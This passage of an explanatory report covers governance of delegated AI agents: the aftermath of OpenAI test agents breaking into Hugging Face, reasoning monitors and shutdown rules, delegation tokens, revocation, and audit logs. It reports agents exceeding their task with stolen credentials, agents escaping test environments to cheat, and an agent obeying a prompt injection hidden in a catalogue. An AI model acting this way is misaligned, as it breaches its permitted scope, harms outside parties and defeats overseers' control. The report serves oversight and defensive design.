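Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents. Without them, outsiders cannot check how clearly OpenAI told the agents to stay within the test. Some agents recognised that they were going beyond their task, and a few refused to take part, so the instructions cannot fully explain what the others did.

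### What the companies changed

OpenAI had no automated monitoring of the agents' reasoning during the tests behind the incident, although it already monitored reasoning in much of its other work. It now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, uses tools in training or tests.

OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But it comes from OpenAI's own analysis after the event, and for that investigation OpenAI had used hindsight to improve its monitoring of the kinds of behaviour involved. The monitors may be less effective in an incident that involves different behaviour.

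An alert helps only if someone acts on it. Under the new rules, staff receive the most serious alerts at any hour and are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also building tools that can stop every test of a given type at once, and it plans for some tests to end automatically if nobody responds.

These rules would not necessarily have changed the decision of 27 June. The staff who investigated that alert knew it was genuine but judged that the test could continue. The 30-minute rule would have helped only if OpenAI had classed the alert among the most serious. OpenAI is therefore writing criteria for which behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and defining who may stop a test or approve its restart. The criteria address the failure of 27 June more directly than faster alerts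 do, but OpenAI was still developing them in August.

The plan also covers who decides about notifying affected parties "where appropriate", but it sets no deadline for notifying them. A later section discusses the laws that might set one.

OpenAI took longer to stop the models than to stop the tests. It had blocked ExploitGym by 20 July. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of research models behind most of the attack. They later found another version from that family and shut it down on 29 July. Even an operator that is trying to stop everything after a complaint about its agent may therefore need several days to find out what it is still running.

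Hugging Face closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day. The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend, so a slow response may have given them extra time, although its disclosure does not include the time of the first alert.

The public accounts changed too. OpenAI's first statement mentioned a "pre-release model", but a week later the company explained that this was an internal research prototype it had never planned to release. An affected company that receives an early notice should expect corrections like this one. Waiting until every detail was certain would have delayed the notice by more than a month, because OpenAI did not publish its full report until 26 August.

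### Other tests that reached outside companies

Models made by Anthropic, Meta and Google also reached outside companies' systems during tests. According to METR, as cited by The Decoder, Anthropic had reported agents escaping from their test environments to cheat on tasks. METR had also documented dozens more incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies. It wants companies to log all such incidents and investigate the most serious in depth, ideally through independent researchers. A common log would allow comparison of delays between companies, which isolated disclosures do not.

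Outside contractors make it harder to establish who knew of an incident first. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that OpenAI described incidents involving Irregular, a testing contractor, and the UK's AI Security Institute as separate from the Hugging Face intrusion. This does not establish what part either organisation played. In general, a developer that relies on a contractor's reports can learn of a problem only from the contractor or from whoever the agent affected. In July, OpenAI did not have to wait for a contractor's report, but discovery still took nine days.

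### What tests can show about delegated work

OpenAI had advantages that few principals have. It owned the model, ran the agents, controlled the test environment and stored the agents' reasoning. If an insurer hired an assessor whose agent entered a roofing supplier's database without permission, the insurer would have none of these advantages. The supplier would have to notice the intrusion and trace it to the assessor, and the assessor would then have to tell the insurer. The insurer could hardly count on finding out sooner than OpenAI did.

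Commercial agents run with more safeguards. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure when they had the software and instructions from its commercial products. Independent researchers have not confirmed this figure, but some reduction is likely, since the tests deliberately ran without those protections. Such safeguards make incidents rarer, but they shorten the delay after one only if they also alert somebody who can act.

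Ordinary mistakes could take longer to discover than the attack on Hugging Face did. The attack set off security alarms because agents used stolen credentials and took over servers. An agent that overlooks a hole in a roof would not set off such alarms, because it uses its own account and opens files it has permission to open. It also returns a plausible estimate, so nobody may notice the mistake until the ceiling leaks.

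The known delays also come only from incidents that somebody discovered. If OpenAI's agents had entered the systems of a company without good detection and left no matching credentials behind, the event might not appear in any timeline. The average delay among published cases is therefore probably shorter than the average for all cases, but no one can tell from the published cases by how much.

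## Showing who an agent acts for and what it may do

When the assessor's agent sends photographs of the damaged roof to the subcontractor, the subcontractor's system first checks the agent's credential, data that proves who is making the request. The credential is valid and belongs to the assessor, a regular customer. It does not show that the work is for the insurer, that the insurer allowed the assessor to pass the photographs on, or how much the assessor may spend. The system would also have accepted photographs from the wrong claim.

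Authentication means checking who is making a request, and authorisation means deciding what the requester may do. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues that current systems can do both without establishing whether an agent's action follows from an instruction given by somebody with authority.

### Where the usual web method stops working

Most web services handle permission with a standard called OAuth. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a traveller who wants an online calendar to show flights booked with an airline. The traveller logs in, sees a request for the calendar to read the bookings, and approves it. The calendar then receives a token, a string of characters that lets it read the bookings and do nothing else, and never receives the traveller's password. A related standard, OpenID Connect,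 adds a token that identifies the person. An identity provider, such as Google, issues that token and confirms it to other services.

This also works for an agent that uses several tools inside one company, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect. Problems start when the agent delegates to an agent at another organisation. Suppose a claims handler at the insurer approves a token that lets the claims agent read claim files. The assessor's agent now needs the photographs, but basic OAuth has no step for passing on part of a permission. If the claims agent hands over its own token, the assessor's agent can open every file that the claims agent can, and the insurer's file store records the claims agent as the reader. If the assessor's agent uses its own credential, nothing connects its request to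 the claims handler's approval. The same problem occurs when the assessor's agent brings in the subcontractor's agent.

*AI Identity* (2026) traces the problem to two assumptions in OAuth: a person is present to give consent, and authority passes only once, from one client to one service. The first is much easier to fix than the second. South and colleagues point out that OAuth's designers wanted access to continue after the user had gone offline. If an agent needs a new permission hours later, an existing extension can send the request to the user's phone while the agent carries on with other work.

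The wrong party can also benefit from an agent's valid credential. Suppose the subcontractor's agent, which cannot open the insurer's policy records, asks the claims agent for the homeowner's claims history. The claims agent has access, treats the request as part of the job and sends the history. Security specialists call this the "confused deputy" problem. Reid and colleagues consider language models especially prone to it because developers generally do not train them to question the authority of whoever sends an instruction.

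### Identifying the agent and its principal

The first step is to give each running copy of an agent its own identifier, tied to a principal who answers for it. If the assessor runs ten copies and one misreads photographs, an identifier for the product or the company cannot show which copy was responsible. Reid and colleagues also warn against letting several agents share an account, because the account's records cannot show whose task each agent was doing.

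Identifiers can be too easy to get. MCP adopted a registration method that gives one to any program automatically, and South's white paper criticises it because the program need not have any link to a real developer or organisation. Methods for identifying software inside a company are hard to use for software that another organisation runs. SPIFFE, for example, issues short-lived identities automatically, but it relies on knowledge and control of the computers where the software runs, and the insurer has neither for the assessor's computers.

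Even a good identifier does not prove that the software behind it is unchanged. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes a commercial AI platform on which add-on agents presented valid credentials, but nothing verified how their software had been built. Someone could have given the same credentials to an agent built from unverified software. The developers fixed this by building these agents on verified software images.

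The next repair is a token that names both the principal and the agent. South and colleagues propose doing this in four steps:

1. The user logs in to an identity provider, which issues a token identifying the user.
2. The user registers the agent with the provider, and the agent gets an identity token of its own.
3. The user signs a delegation token that refers to both identities and sets out what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where a service can check whether the user has withdrawn it.
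4. The agent presents the delegation token to a service, which verifies it and both identities before granting access.

The signature is cryptographic, so the service can detect a forged or altered token. The service can then confirm that the caller is an AI agent acting for a particular person and that this person granted the permission.

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of OpenID Connect, includes a sample token for an agent that manages email. The token identifies the running copy of the agent, its model and provider, and the user who delegated the task. It also gives the purpose of the delegation and expires after 24 hours. Its listed permissions allow the agent to read and draft email and view a calendar, but not to send email.

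The proposals do not yet use the same fields for the user and the agent. In the tokens that South's white paper describes, the "sub" (subject) field holds the user and a separate field holds the agent. In the sample token for the email agent, "sub" holds the agent and the user goes elsewhere. Neither is an error, because the two are different kinds of token, but a system that expected one and received the other could record the agent as the customer.

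### Authority that can only narrow

A token with two names is enough for one handover. A longer chain also needs a way to enforce Darapaneni and colleagues' rule that no agent passes on more authority than it received. Specialists call this attenuation. The table applies the rule to the insurer's chain, using invented limits.

| Grant | What the agent may do on this claim | Spending limit | Expiry |
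|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer to its claims agent | Read the whole claim file, have the damage analysed and costed, recommend a payment | $1,000 | Friday, 17:00 |
| Claims agent to assessor's agent | Read the photographs, have them analysed, estimate the repair cost | $500 | Wednesday, 17:00 |
| Assessor's agent to subcontractor's agent | Read the photographs of the roof, describe the damage | $50 | Tuesday, 12:00 |

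Let S be the set of permitted actions and data in a grant, L its spending limit and t its expiry. The chain is valid only if

S₃ ⊆ S₂ ⊆ S₁, L₃ ≤ L₂ ≤ L₁ and t₃ ≤ t₂ ≤ t₁

where ⊆ means "contains nothing that is missing from". Suppose the subcontractor's agent asks the insurer's file store for a photograph of the roof on Tuesday at 10:00. The store checks the signature on every grant, confirms that each grant stays within the one before it, and makes sure that none has expired or been revoked. It then checks the request against the last grant and releases the photograph. It would refuse a request for the homeowner's bank details, which the last grant does not include. It would also refuse the photograph at 14:00, although the other two grants would still be valid. If the assessor's agent had written a limit of $600 into the last grant, the whole chain would fail the check.

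There are two ways to produce narrower tokens. Under an OAuth extension called Token Exchange, the agent asks a central server for a token with fewer permissions. The server can apply one policy and withdraw permissions easily, but every request takes time, and all the firms must be willing to rely on the server. With newer formats called Macaroons and Biscuits, the agent adds restrictions to its own token and passes it on without contacting the issuer. Checking these tokens can be fast. Tallam cites a Biscuit-based design by Prakash that verified a token in 0.049 milliseconds and rejected all 600 attacks in its tests.

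Narrowing limits the size of each grant but not the total of all grants. The assessor's agent could authorise five subcontractors to spend $400 each, stay within its own $500 limit every time and commit the insurer to $2,000. To prevent this, some system has to keep a running total. A central server can do this easily, but agents that narrow tokens by themselves may have no record of what other agents have already granted.

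Permissions can also combine to reveal information nobody meant to share. One agent may be allowed to see a homeowner's address, and another may be allowed to see when the family will be away during repairs. An agent that receives both can work out which house will be empty and when. Tallam calls this "aggregation inference" and considers it unsolved in general, though a system can forbid known combinations and record which sources contributed to a result. Narrow permissions can also lead to incomplete work. In Tallam's example, an analyst asks for a company's liabilities, but the agent that retrieves documents cannot open a restricted memo about one of them. The analyst can still be given a partial summary, as long as nobody presents it as complete.

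Limits must also reach the next system in a form it can apply. *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft by Bucci and Lu for an industry group called the Decentralized Identity Foundation, warns that a system that receives only some of the conditions may authorise more than the principal intended. South and colleagues suggest that the receiving agent send back its interpretation for approval. In their example, a project-management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data in plain language. The accounting agent replies that it understands the request as read-only access to two columns of a named dataset, and the user or the first agent confirms this.

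A language model can still mistranslate an instruction, and a busy reviewer can miss the mistake. South and colleagues therefore want fixed rules on which data an agent can reach, with plain-language instructions only as guidance. This is sensible because a fixed rule holds even if someone tricks the agent, though it depends on the organisation that applies it. When a grant expires, the subcontractor's agent can't fetch more photographs, but the expiry does not delete copies the subcontractor has already made.

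### Expiry, revocation and the time of the check

Permissions can change while an agent works, so it matters when a system checks them. Tallam compares three policies. A check at the start is simple, but the agent may continue with authority it has since lost. A check at every access catches the change but may stop a job halfway. A check before delivery keeps results from someone no longer allowed to see them, but may waste the work already done. An insurer might combine these policies by checking every time an agent opens a file and again before it pays.

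Withdrawing a permission is hardest when agents have narrowed their own tokens and passed them on, because the issuer may not know who holds them. South's white paper calls the problem largely unsolved. If the insurer revokes its claims agent's authority on Monday, the subcontractor's agent may still hold a token that looks valid until Tuesday noon. An OpenID Foundation standard, the Shared Signals Framework, lets organisations notify each other of such changes almost immediately, but every firm in the chain would have to support it and act on the notices.

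Short expiry times reduce the damage, but agents can do a lot in a few minutes. If an agent performs v operations per second and its token remains valid for T seconds after the principal withdraws permission, it can perform up to v × T unauthorised operations. At five files a second, a token with ten minutes left allows 3,000. A token limited to 50 uses would cap the number at 50, however fast the agent worked. Tallam cites an analysis by Parakhin in which use limits cut unauthorised operations by a factor of 120 compared with time limits, though the factor depends on the agent's speed and the limits chosen. Use limits do little when a single use, such as a large payment, can cause the harm.

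No method closes the gap completely. Bucci and Lu point out that a principal may revoke a permission just as the agent uses it, so organisations need a rule for whether an action in progress may finish. A later section covers the separate problem of stopping a running task. The white paper also distinguishes revoking a credential from removing the agent's identity. A compromised agent that loses only its current token may keep its registration and obtain a new token.

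Systems also need to refuse access when a check fails. On the platform Tallam describes, the software sometimes failed to restrict a user's session to one workspace and then continued with wider access. In another fault, the system reported that a user had entered a workspace although the restriction was not in place. Both faults came from ordinary engineering decisions, without any attacker, and the fix for both was to refuse access when the restriction failed. Bucci and Lu recommend the same default. Tallam acknowledges that cases from one platform don't prove the general model, but they show that a system can report a limit it isn't applying.

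### A purchase limit lowered too late

Reid and colleagues give an invented example of what can go wrong when an agent checks its authority only once. A company wants to buy server hardware and lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000. The agent negotiates with a supplier's agent in an online marketplace over several days. Partway through, the person responsible realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. The purchasing agent checked the limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above $10,000.

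The supplier may already have set the hardware aside, so the practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process. The law may not favour the buyer. South and colleagues describe the doctrine of apparent authority, under which a principal can be responsible for an act that a reasonable outsider believed it had authorised. It is uncertain how courts will apply this to AI agents, but a supplier that saw a signed limit of $20,000 could reasonably argue that the buyer is responsible.

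More detailed tokens would not have prevented the purchase by themselves, because the supplier could have verified the agent, the buyer and the original limit and found all three genuine. A token that expired daily would have helped if the company's system had put the new limit into the next one. The more direct remedy is to check the limit again immediately before the agent commits. Reid and colleagues recommend that the agent ask for confirmation at that point, and that the marketplace allow a cooling-off period for the buyer to cancel. They also suggest that both agents send a structured statement of the terms before closing, which people or monitoring software could compare with the current limit.

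These measures all slow the sale, and a supplier may be unwilling to hold stock while a buyer reconsiders. They also work only because somebody noticed the wrong figure. If nobody had, a purchase for $18,000 would have passed every check.

### What organisations use and what remains a draft

Organisations in 2026 can use OAuth to control agents within their own systems, and can buy products that register and manage agents, such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID. They cannot yet rely on a common method when delegation passes through several firms. In April 2026, *AI Identity* found no widely deployed token format that carries a verifiable delegation chain, and described a draft on the subject at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, as at an early stage. O'Reilly's article also found that no approach to delegation between agents had reached mainstream use. Its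 writer is developing one of the candidates, the Agent Identity Protocol, and so has an interest in saying that none is established, but *AI Identity* supports the finding.

Bucci and Lu's report is at an even earlier stage. The Decentralized Identity Foundation labels it a "pre-draft", and its abstract still reads "add text here". It describes the problem but does not specify a token. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. According to Tallam, the framework acknowledges new authorisation problems but leaves the details to technical standards that, as of May 2026, did not exist for systems of several agents.

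Payment networks are further ahead. Besides Mastercard's Agent Pay, Reid and colleagues list Visa Intelligent Commerce and Stripe's wallet for agents among the systems now in production. One reason may be that banks and merchants already belong to card networks with shared rules and dispute procedures, whereas an insurer and its assessor's subcontractor may have no agreement with each other.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which was new in October 2025, shows how a payment can include proof of what the customer wanted. South's white paper describes two signed documents. An "Intent Mandate" records the customer's instruction, such as to buy a particular jacket for less than $100. When the agent has found one, the customer signs a "Cart Mandate" for that purchase. If the customer authorised the purchase in advance, the agent can create the Cart Mandate itself, but only if the purchase meets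 the conditions exactly. The protocol suits a purchase with a clear item and price better than an instruction to assess the damage to a roof.

Most of these methods don't cover agents that operate a web browser. These agents click the same buttons as their users, so a website can hardly tell the two apart. Web Bot Auth, a proposal at the IETF, adds a signature that identifies the platform running the agent. The website could then block a platform that misbehaves, but the signature would not show what the user had allowed the agent to do.

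### Privacy, lock-in and bad decisions within the rules

If a chain identifies everybody, the subcontractor would learn which insurers the assessor works for, which the assessor may want to keep confidential. South and colleagues raise a larger concern about identity providers, which could track an agent across every service it uses and build a profile of the person behind it. Giving the user a different pseudonym at each service would make this harder. So would "verifiable credentials", which let the holder reveal only what a service needs to know. The subcontractor could then confirm that an authorised insurer had approved the work without learning which one. These methods add complexity, and somebody would still need a way to identify the insurer if the homeowner later complained. The main choice is therefore who can uncover the names and under what conditions.

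Companies may also come to depend on one supplier's identity system. South's white paper reports that vendors are developing their own methods, which have limited compatibility, and Reid and colleagues add that no institution is clearly responsible for connecting them. The white paper suggests a gateway that accepts a detailed agent token and exchanges it for the simple key that an older system needs. This is practical, but the older system then receives only the gateway's key. Unless the gateway keeps a record linking that key to the original grant, actions in the older system can't be traced back to the grant. The next section discusses such records.

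Even a perfect chain shows only that the agent had permission. Bucci and Lu separate the right to act from the ability to do the work well. They note that a system can stay within its authority and still produce a bad result if the principal set the limits badly. For example, Darapaneni and colleagues' purchasing agent placed forty overpriced orders and stayed within its limit on each one.

People may also grant permission without much thought. South's white paper describes an advertising agent that turns one instruction into hundreds of changes within seconds. If the agent asked for approval each time, its user would probably start approving without reading. The paper recommends setting general limits in advance and having the agent ask a person only when an action is unusual or risky. This reduces the number of requests, but makes it more important to set the original limits well. If a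 claims handler gives every agent a $5,000 limit to avoid interruptions, payments within that limit will have valid signatures even though nobody considered them individually.

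## Recording which actions belong to which delegated task

A signed grant can prove that the subcontractor's agent had permission to open the roof photographs. If the homeowner later complains that somebody shared pictures of a bedroom, the insurer needs a list of every action that agents took for this claim, excluding their work on other claims. Each firm may have a complete log of its agent's actions and still be unable to produce that list.

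### What logs and traces record

An entry in an audit log typically gives the time, the account used, the action, the file or record involved and whether the action succeeded. South points out that many systems log an agent's request exactly as they would log one from the user it works for, so an entry under the claims handler's name may describe something the handler never did. Tokens that name both the user and the agent solve this problem if the log keeps both names.

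A trace adds links between entries. Software divides its work into "spans", each covering one operation. All the spans of one request share a trace ID, and each span holds the ID of the span that caused it. When a program calls another over the web, it can send the trace ID and the calling span's ID in a standard header, so the second program's spans join the same trace. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes software and naming rules for tracing.

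*Observability in Agentic Networking*, a proposal for Kubernetes, a widely used platform that runs software across many computers, includes a worked example. An agent consults its model and then calls a tool to delete a customer's data. The request reaches a gateway, a program that stands between the agent and its tools. No rule allows the deletion, so the gateway refuses it, records that it fell back on its "default-deny" rule and writes an audit entry. All the steps share a trace ID, and each step after the first links to the one that caused it.

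An investigator could follow this trace from the refusal back to the model call, but it would not show which task the agent was working on. The proposal would also pass along an identifier for the user who delegated authority, but that user may have given the agent several tasks on the same day.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "attribution gap" for requests that carry valid credentials but that nobody can connect to a task a person authorised. The paper describes them as more dangerous than requests without credentials, because they look legitimate. It cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their environments. It concludes that, if the survey is representative, about three-quarters of deployments lack accountability. That conclusion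 is too strong, because an organisation outside the 28% may still be able to trace agents' actions in most of its environments.

### Causes and authority

Researchers at Splunk, a company that sells software for analysing logs, argued in June 2026 that more complete logs and traces of the usual kind cannot establish which actions belong to which delegated task. A trace records which step caused which, while a delegation determines whose authority each step used, so grouping events by delegation can give different results from grouping them by cause.

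Suppose the assessor's agent starts an estimate in the afternoon, and a scheduled job finishes it at night. The job begins a new trace, but both parts of the work use the insurer's authority for the same task, so one delegation covers two traces. If the agent looks up tile prices for three insurers' claims in a single request, one trace contains work under three delegations. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for systems of many agents, also distinguishes traces from delegations and therefore gives them separate IDs.

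In an invented example, the insurer gives the assessor's agent two tasks about the same house. Delegation A is to estimate the repair cost. Delegation B is to find out whether the damage is older than the policy, and for this task the agent may consult an outside firm. The agent works on both at once through one account, and the log contains six events.

| Event | Logged action | Trace |
|---|---|---|
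| 1 | Opened the roof photographs | T1 |
| 2 | Opened the policy record | T2 |
| 3 | Searched tile prices | T3 |
| 4 | Searched storm records | T4 |
| 5 | Added a note to the claim file | T5 |
| 6 | Sent photographs to an outside firm | T6 |

At least two assignments of events to delegations fit this log.

| Assignment | Events under delegation A | Events under delegation B |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted sharing | 1, 3, 5 | 2, 4, 6 |
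| Unpermitted sharing | 1, 3, 6 | 2, 4, 5 |

If event 6 belonged to delegation B, the agent had permission to send the photographs. If it belonged to delegation A, the agent did not, because the insurer had not allowed it to send them while estimating a price. The log's six entries show the same times, actions and traces in both cases.

The Splunk researchers give a similar case with five events in a document store and the chat service Slack. An agent reads two documents, searches a sales channel, posts a draft summary there and writes a report. An investigator finds one task when grouping these events by time, two when grouping them by tool, and five when grouping them by trace.

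### The proof and its assumption

The general result needs little mathematics. Let E be the set of logged events, C the causal links between them and a their attributes, such as time, account and action. Let R be the relation that connects each event to its delegation. Ordinary logging turns

(E, C, a, R) into (E, C, a)

because it has no field for R. Now take any log with at least two events, and two delegations. Choose some of the events, but not all, as a group S. Assign S to one delegation and the remaining events to the other. Then do the same with a different group, S′. The two choices give different versions of R, but once logging drops R, the same log remains. No method that starts from that log alone can tell which version is true. For six events and two delegations that each have at least one event, there are 2⁶ − 2 = 62 possible assignments.

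The proof is short because it assumes that nothing in the log depends on R, but real logs usually contain clues. A search for tile prices probably belongs to the cost estimate, and the text of the note in event 5 might reveal its purpose. Such clues rule out many of the 62 assignments, but they may leave it unclear which task event 6 belongs to, and the insurer could hardly accuse the assessor of a breach based on a guess. The proof shows that collecting more entries of the same kind does not guarantee an answer, but it does not measure how often investigators fail in practice.

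An operator can also make the assumption false on purpose by starting a fresh copy of the agent for each delegation and never giving one copy two jobs. The copy's identifier would then be enough to match all six events to their delegations. If the copies passed work to other agents, a record of which copy had started which would also be needed.

### A gateway that records the delegation

The Splunk researchers' remedy is to record the delegation when an agent uses a tool, so that nobody has to reconstruct it later. Their gateway intercepts each call, attaches the delegation's ID, translates the action into a common vocabulary and sends the record to a log store. It does not need to read the agent's instructions or file contents. Every record holds the time, an event ID, the delegation ID, the user who started the delegation, the agent, the tool and the type of action. In the six-event example,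 the record for event 6 would include either A or B.

When an agent passes work on, the new delegation can get its own ID and a link to its parent, the delegation it came from. In the insurer's chain, D1 would be the grant to the claims agent, D2 the grant to the assessor's agent, with D1 as its parent, and D3 the grant to the subcontractor's agent, with D2 as its parent. A search for D1 and its descendants would return all the recorded work on the claim, even where the traces break. The researchers call this record of parents and children the delegation's lineage.

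Such a search gives the right answer only if four conditions hold:

- **A delegation ID keeps one meaning.** If the assessor reused D2 for another claim, the search would mix two homeowners' records.
- **Delegation IDs stay separate from trace IDs.** A system that forced them to match would split the afternoon's and the night's work on one estimate.
- **Every new agent or delegation keeps its lineage.** It can inherit the existing ID or name that ID as its parent.
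- **Different systems use the same names for actions and resources.** One tool may call an action "add collaborator" and another "create link", and a search for shared files has to find both.

The researchers add a fifth condition for records that may serve as evidence. The gateway has to issue or validate the ID and tie it to a principal whose identity it has checked. If the agent could write the ID itself, a compromised agent could record its actions under somebody else's delegation.

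The third condition requires a lineage, but the mandatory fields do not include the parent's ID, so agents may inherit the original ID. That is enough to find all the work on a claim. However, every record would point to the same grant, so the records would not show that the subcontractor had a $50 limit while the assessor had $500.

Once records carry a delegation ID, an operator can also see when a task is growing beyond its purpose. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks for a summary of the last quarter's sales. The agent reads the sales figures, searches customer records, opens a table of employees' pay, and posts a detailed breakdown in a large chat channel. These appear as four unrelated events in an ordinary log. With a shared delegation ID, a simple program could detect that the agent had moved to a new kind of sensitive data and shared it, although nobody had widened the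 grant.

The program could not distinguish an agent misled by a malicious document from one that needed the pay data. The record puts an action under a delegation because the agent used that delegation's authority, whether or not the principal wanted the action. Darapaneni and colleagues' purchasing agent obeyed an instruction hidden in a vendor's catalogue, and its forty purchases would still have been correctly recorded under its employer's delegation.

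*SARC* (2026), a design for governing agents through the structure of their software, puts more into each record. Every entry lists the whole chain from the first principal to the agent that acted, which agent chose the action, which one carried it out and which tool it used. It also records the authority that everyone in the chain shared at that moment and the result of each rule check. An investigator can understand an entry without looking up any parents. In the insurer's chain, however, listing the whole chain would reveal the insurer's name to the subcontractor.

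*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* keeps sensitive details out of messages by sending only short identifiers that point to protected records. However, an investigator who cannot open those records learns very little from the identifiers.

### Why a session number is not enough

Many systems already number each conversation or task, but these session numbers don't reliably show which delegation an action belongs to. If a claims handler gives an agent two tasks in one conversation, both have the same number. One delegation can also spread over several numbers, with nothing in them to link them, because a sub-agent or a second attempt after a failure may start a new session.

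A "delegation ID" field is useful only when a system outside the agent controls what goes into it and records which delegation came from which. If agents can fill it in as free text, two agents could use the same label for different jobs, a sub-agent could leave the label out, and any agent could enter a false one.

### What the tests of the gateway showed

The researchers tested their design in a simulation with 10,000 users and 100,000 agents, and in a small working system that made real tool calls. The simulation included parallel searches in several tools, agents that started other agents, and jobs with many failed attempts. Only 60% to 80% of the events carried a trace ID, as in real systems with uneven records.

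Grouping events by trace worked badly for two of the three workflows. In the parallel work, a typical delegation consisted of 35 unconnected pieces, and grouping by trace recovered 6% of a delegation's events in the median case. In the jobs with failed attempts, the figures were 55 pieces and 4%. Where agents started other agents, grouping by trace recovered every event in the median case, because each delegation happened to produce one connected trace. The researchers describe this as a coincidence of their setup, but it means that the test closest to the insurer's chain did not show the problem they were trying to demonstrate.

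Two other methods, which grouped events by time or combined several clues, recovered every event in the median case for all three kinds of work. This measure ignores events that a method wrongly includes, so a method that put a whole day's events under one delegation would also score 100%.

The researchers therefore also counted how many different groupings fitted the records. For the time-based method, the median ranged from 130 to 10,856, depending on the kind of work. These figures are uncertain because the researchers list 10,856 under the time-based method in their table but attribute it to grouping by trace in their discussion.

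The gateway's perfect score follows from its design, as the researchers acknowledge, so it is not a finding. The gateway recorded the correct delegation for each event and later returned that record. The score also applies only to calls that went through the gateway, about 80% of them in the simulation.

The measurements of overhead are more informative. The extra fields increased each record from 341 to 588 bytes, so a million actions a day would add about 247 megabytes daily. The gateway added at most 0.29 milliseconds to 95% of calls. These figures come from a small system that produced only about 70,000 events, and the researchers expect higher overhead in a large one. Searches were easier to write, though they ran no faster. Answering a question had taken 6 to 14 steps, such as joining two tools' logs or matching different names for one user, and now took 1 to 3.

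The researchers' employer has a commercial interest in better records of agents' work. Splunk's documentation page *A2A* describes a feature that gives customers a single trace across agents that communicate through the Agent2Agent protocol. The researchers' argument implies that a single trace would not be enough to show which delegation each step belonged to. Readers can check the researchers' proof without trusting them, but the choice of simulated workflows is harder to check. A test on a company's real logs, with investigators who did not know the answers, would be more convincing.

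### Using the gateway across an organisational boundary

Inside one company, a single gateway can issue every delegation ID, and administrators can block any route around it. The insurer's chain has three companies, and none can impose a gateway on the others.

The organisations would first have to agree on who issues the IDs. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) explains that each handover in the protocol is a new request, which makes the intermediary the direct caller of the next agent. The subcontractor's gateway can therefore check that a request comes from the assessor, but it has had no direct contact with the insurer's claims handler. The paper separates the current caller from the authority it inherited. A log needs the same separation, with one field for the assessor as the caller and another for the insurer's delegation.

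Each firm could issue an ID for each grant it makes. The insurer would issue D1 and D2, and the assessor would issue D3 and name D2 as its parent. Each ID would also need to include its issuer's name, because another insurer might use D2 for a different claim.

The link between D3 and D2 would still depend on the assessor reporting it correctly. If the assessor's software named the wrong parent, the subcontractor's work would appear under another homeowner's claim, and nothing would cause the subcontractor's gateway to reject it. The signed chains of grants described in the previous section could prevent this if the log recorded which signed grant each ID referred to. *AIP* (2026) proposes such a chain under the name Agent Identity Protocol and notes that the Agent2Agent protocol itself has no mechanism for recording a delegation for audit.

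If the subcontractor has no gateway, the insurer can learn that the assessor sent out photographs and received a description, but not what happened to the photographs in between. A missing gateway at the assessor is worse, because the subcontractor's records then have no link to D2. Even if the subcontractor recorded every action, the insurer's search stops at the assessor and doesn't find those records.

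If each of the three firms attached the correct IDs in 90% of jobs, and their failures were independent, the full lineage would be recorded in about 73% of jobs (0.9³). Agents can also work outside the systems a gateway covers. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face partly from another company's infrastructure, and a gateway in front of OpenAI's own tools would probably not have recorded the commands they ran from there.

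Splitting work among delegations can also hide misuse. The Splunk researchers describe an insider who reads ten sensitive documents through ten separate delegations, then uses an eleventh to send the material out. Within one company, an analyst could still connect the eleven delegations, because each leads back to the same person. If the insider spread them over several operators, each operator would see only a few small, permitted jobs.

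### Telling "not delegated" from "not recorded"

When a gateway cannot find the delegation behind an action, the Splunk researchers' design requires it to record the action anyway and mark it "unbound" or "unknown".

| What the log contains | What may have happened |
|---|---|
| An entry with a delegation ID | The gateway saw the action and knew the delegation |
| An entry marked "unbound" or "unknown" | The gateway saw the action, but there was no delegation or the ID had been lost on the way |
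| No entry | There was no action, or the action bypassed the gateway |

The explicit mark is better than an empty field, which could also mean that the software was too old to fill it in. But a nightly clean-up job that nobody delegated would get the same mark as a delegated transfer of photographs that had lost its ID. Firms could avoid this by using one mark for jobs that start without a principal and another for calls that should have had an ID. They would have to agree in advance which jobs can start without a principal, or an agent's operator could explain away a missing ID by calling the action routine maintenance.

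A missing entry is harder to interpret. If the operator forces every call through the gateway, a missing entry is good evidence that the agent did not use the tool. Without such a rule, the researchers suggest comparing the log with a list of the tools the gateway covers and treating a listed tool with no entries as a possible warning. This would often be weak evidence, because the agent may not have needed the tool.

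Comparing the gateway's log with the tool's own log would work better. If the insurer's file store recorded twelve downloads by the assessor's agent and the gateway recorded eleven, one download bypassed the gateway. The insurer can do this for its own file store, but for the assessor's systems it would need the assessor's logs and a reason to trust them, which the next section discusses.

### What current conventions and proposals record

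The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol does little by itself to record which actions belong to which delegated task. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) concludes that production use will need richer records and audit trails than the protocol guarantees. The A2A project's guidance recommends, but does not require, that both sides of a call take part in tracing and pass on trace IDs.

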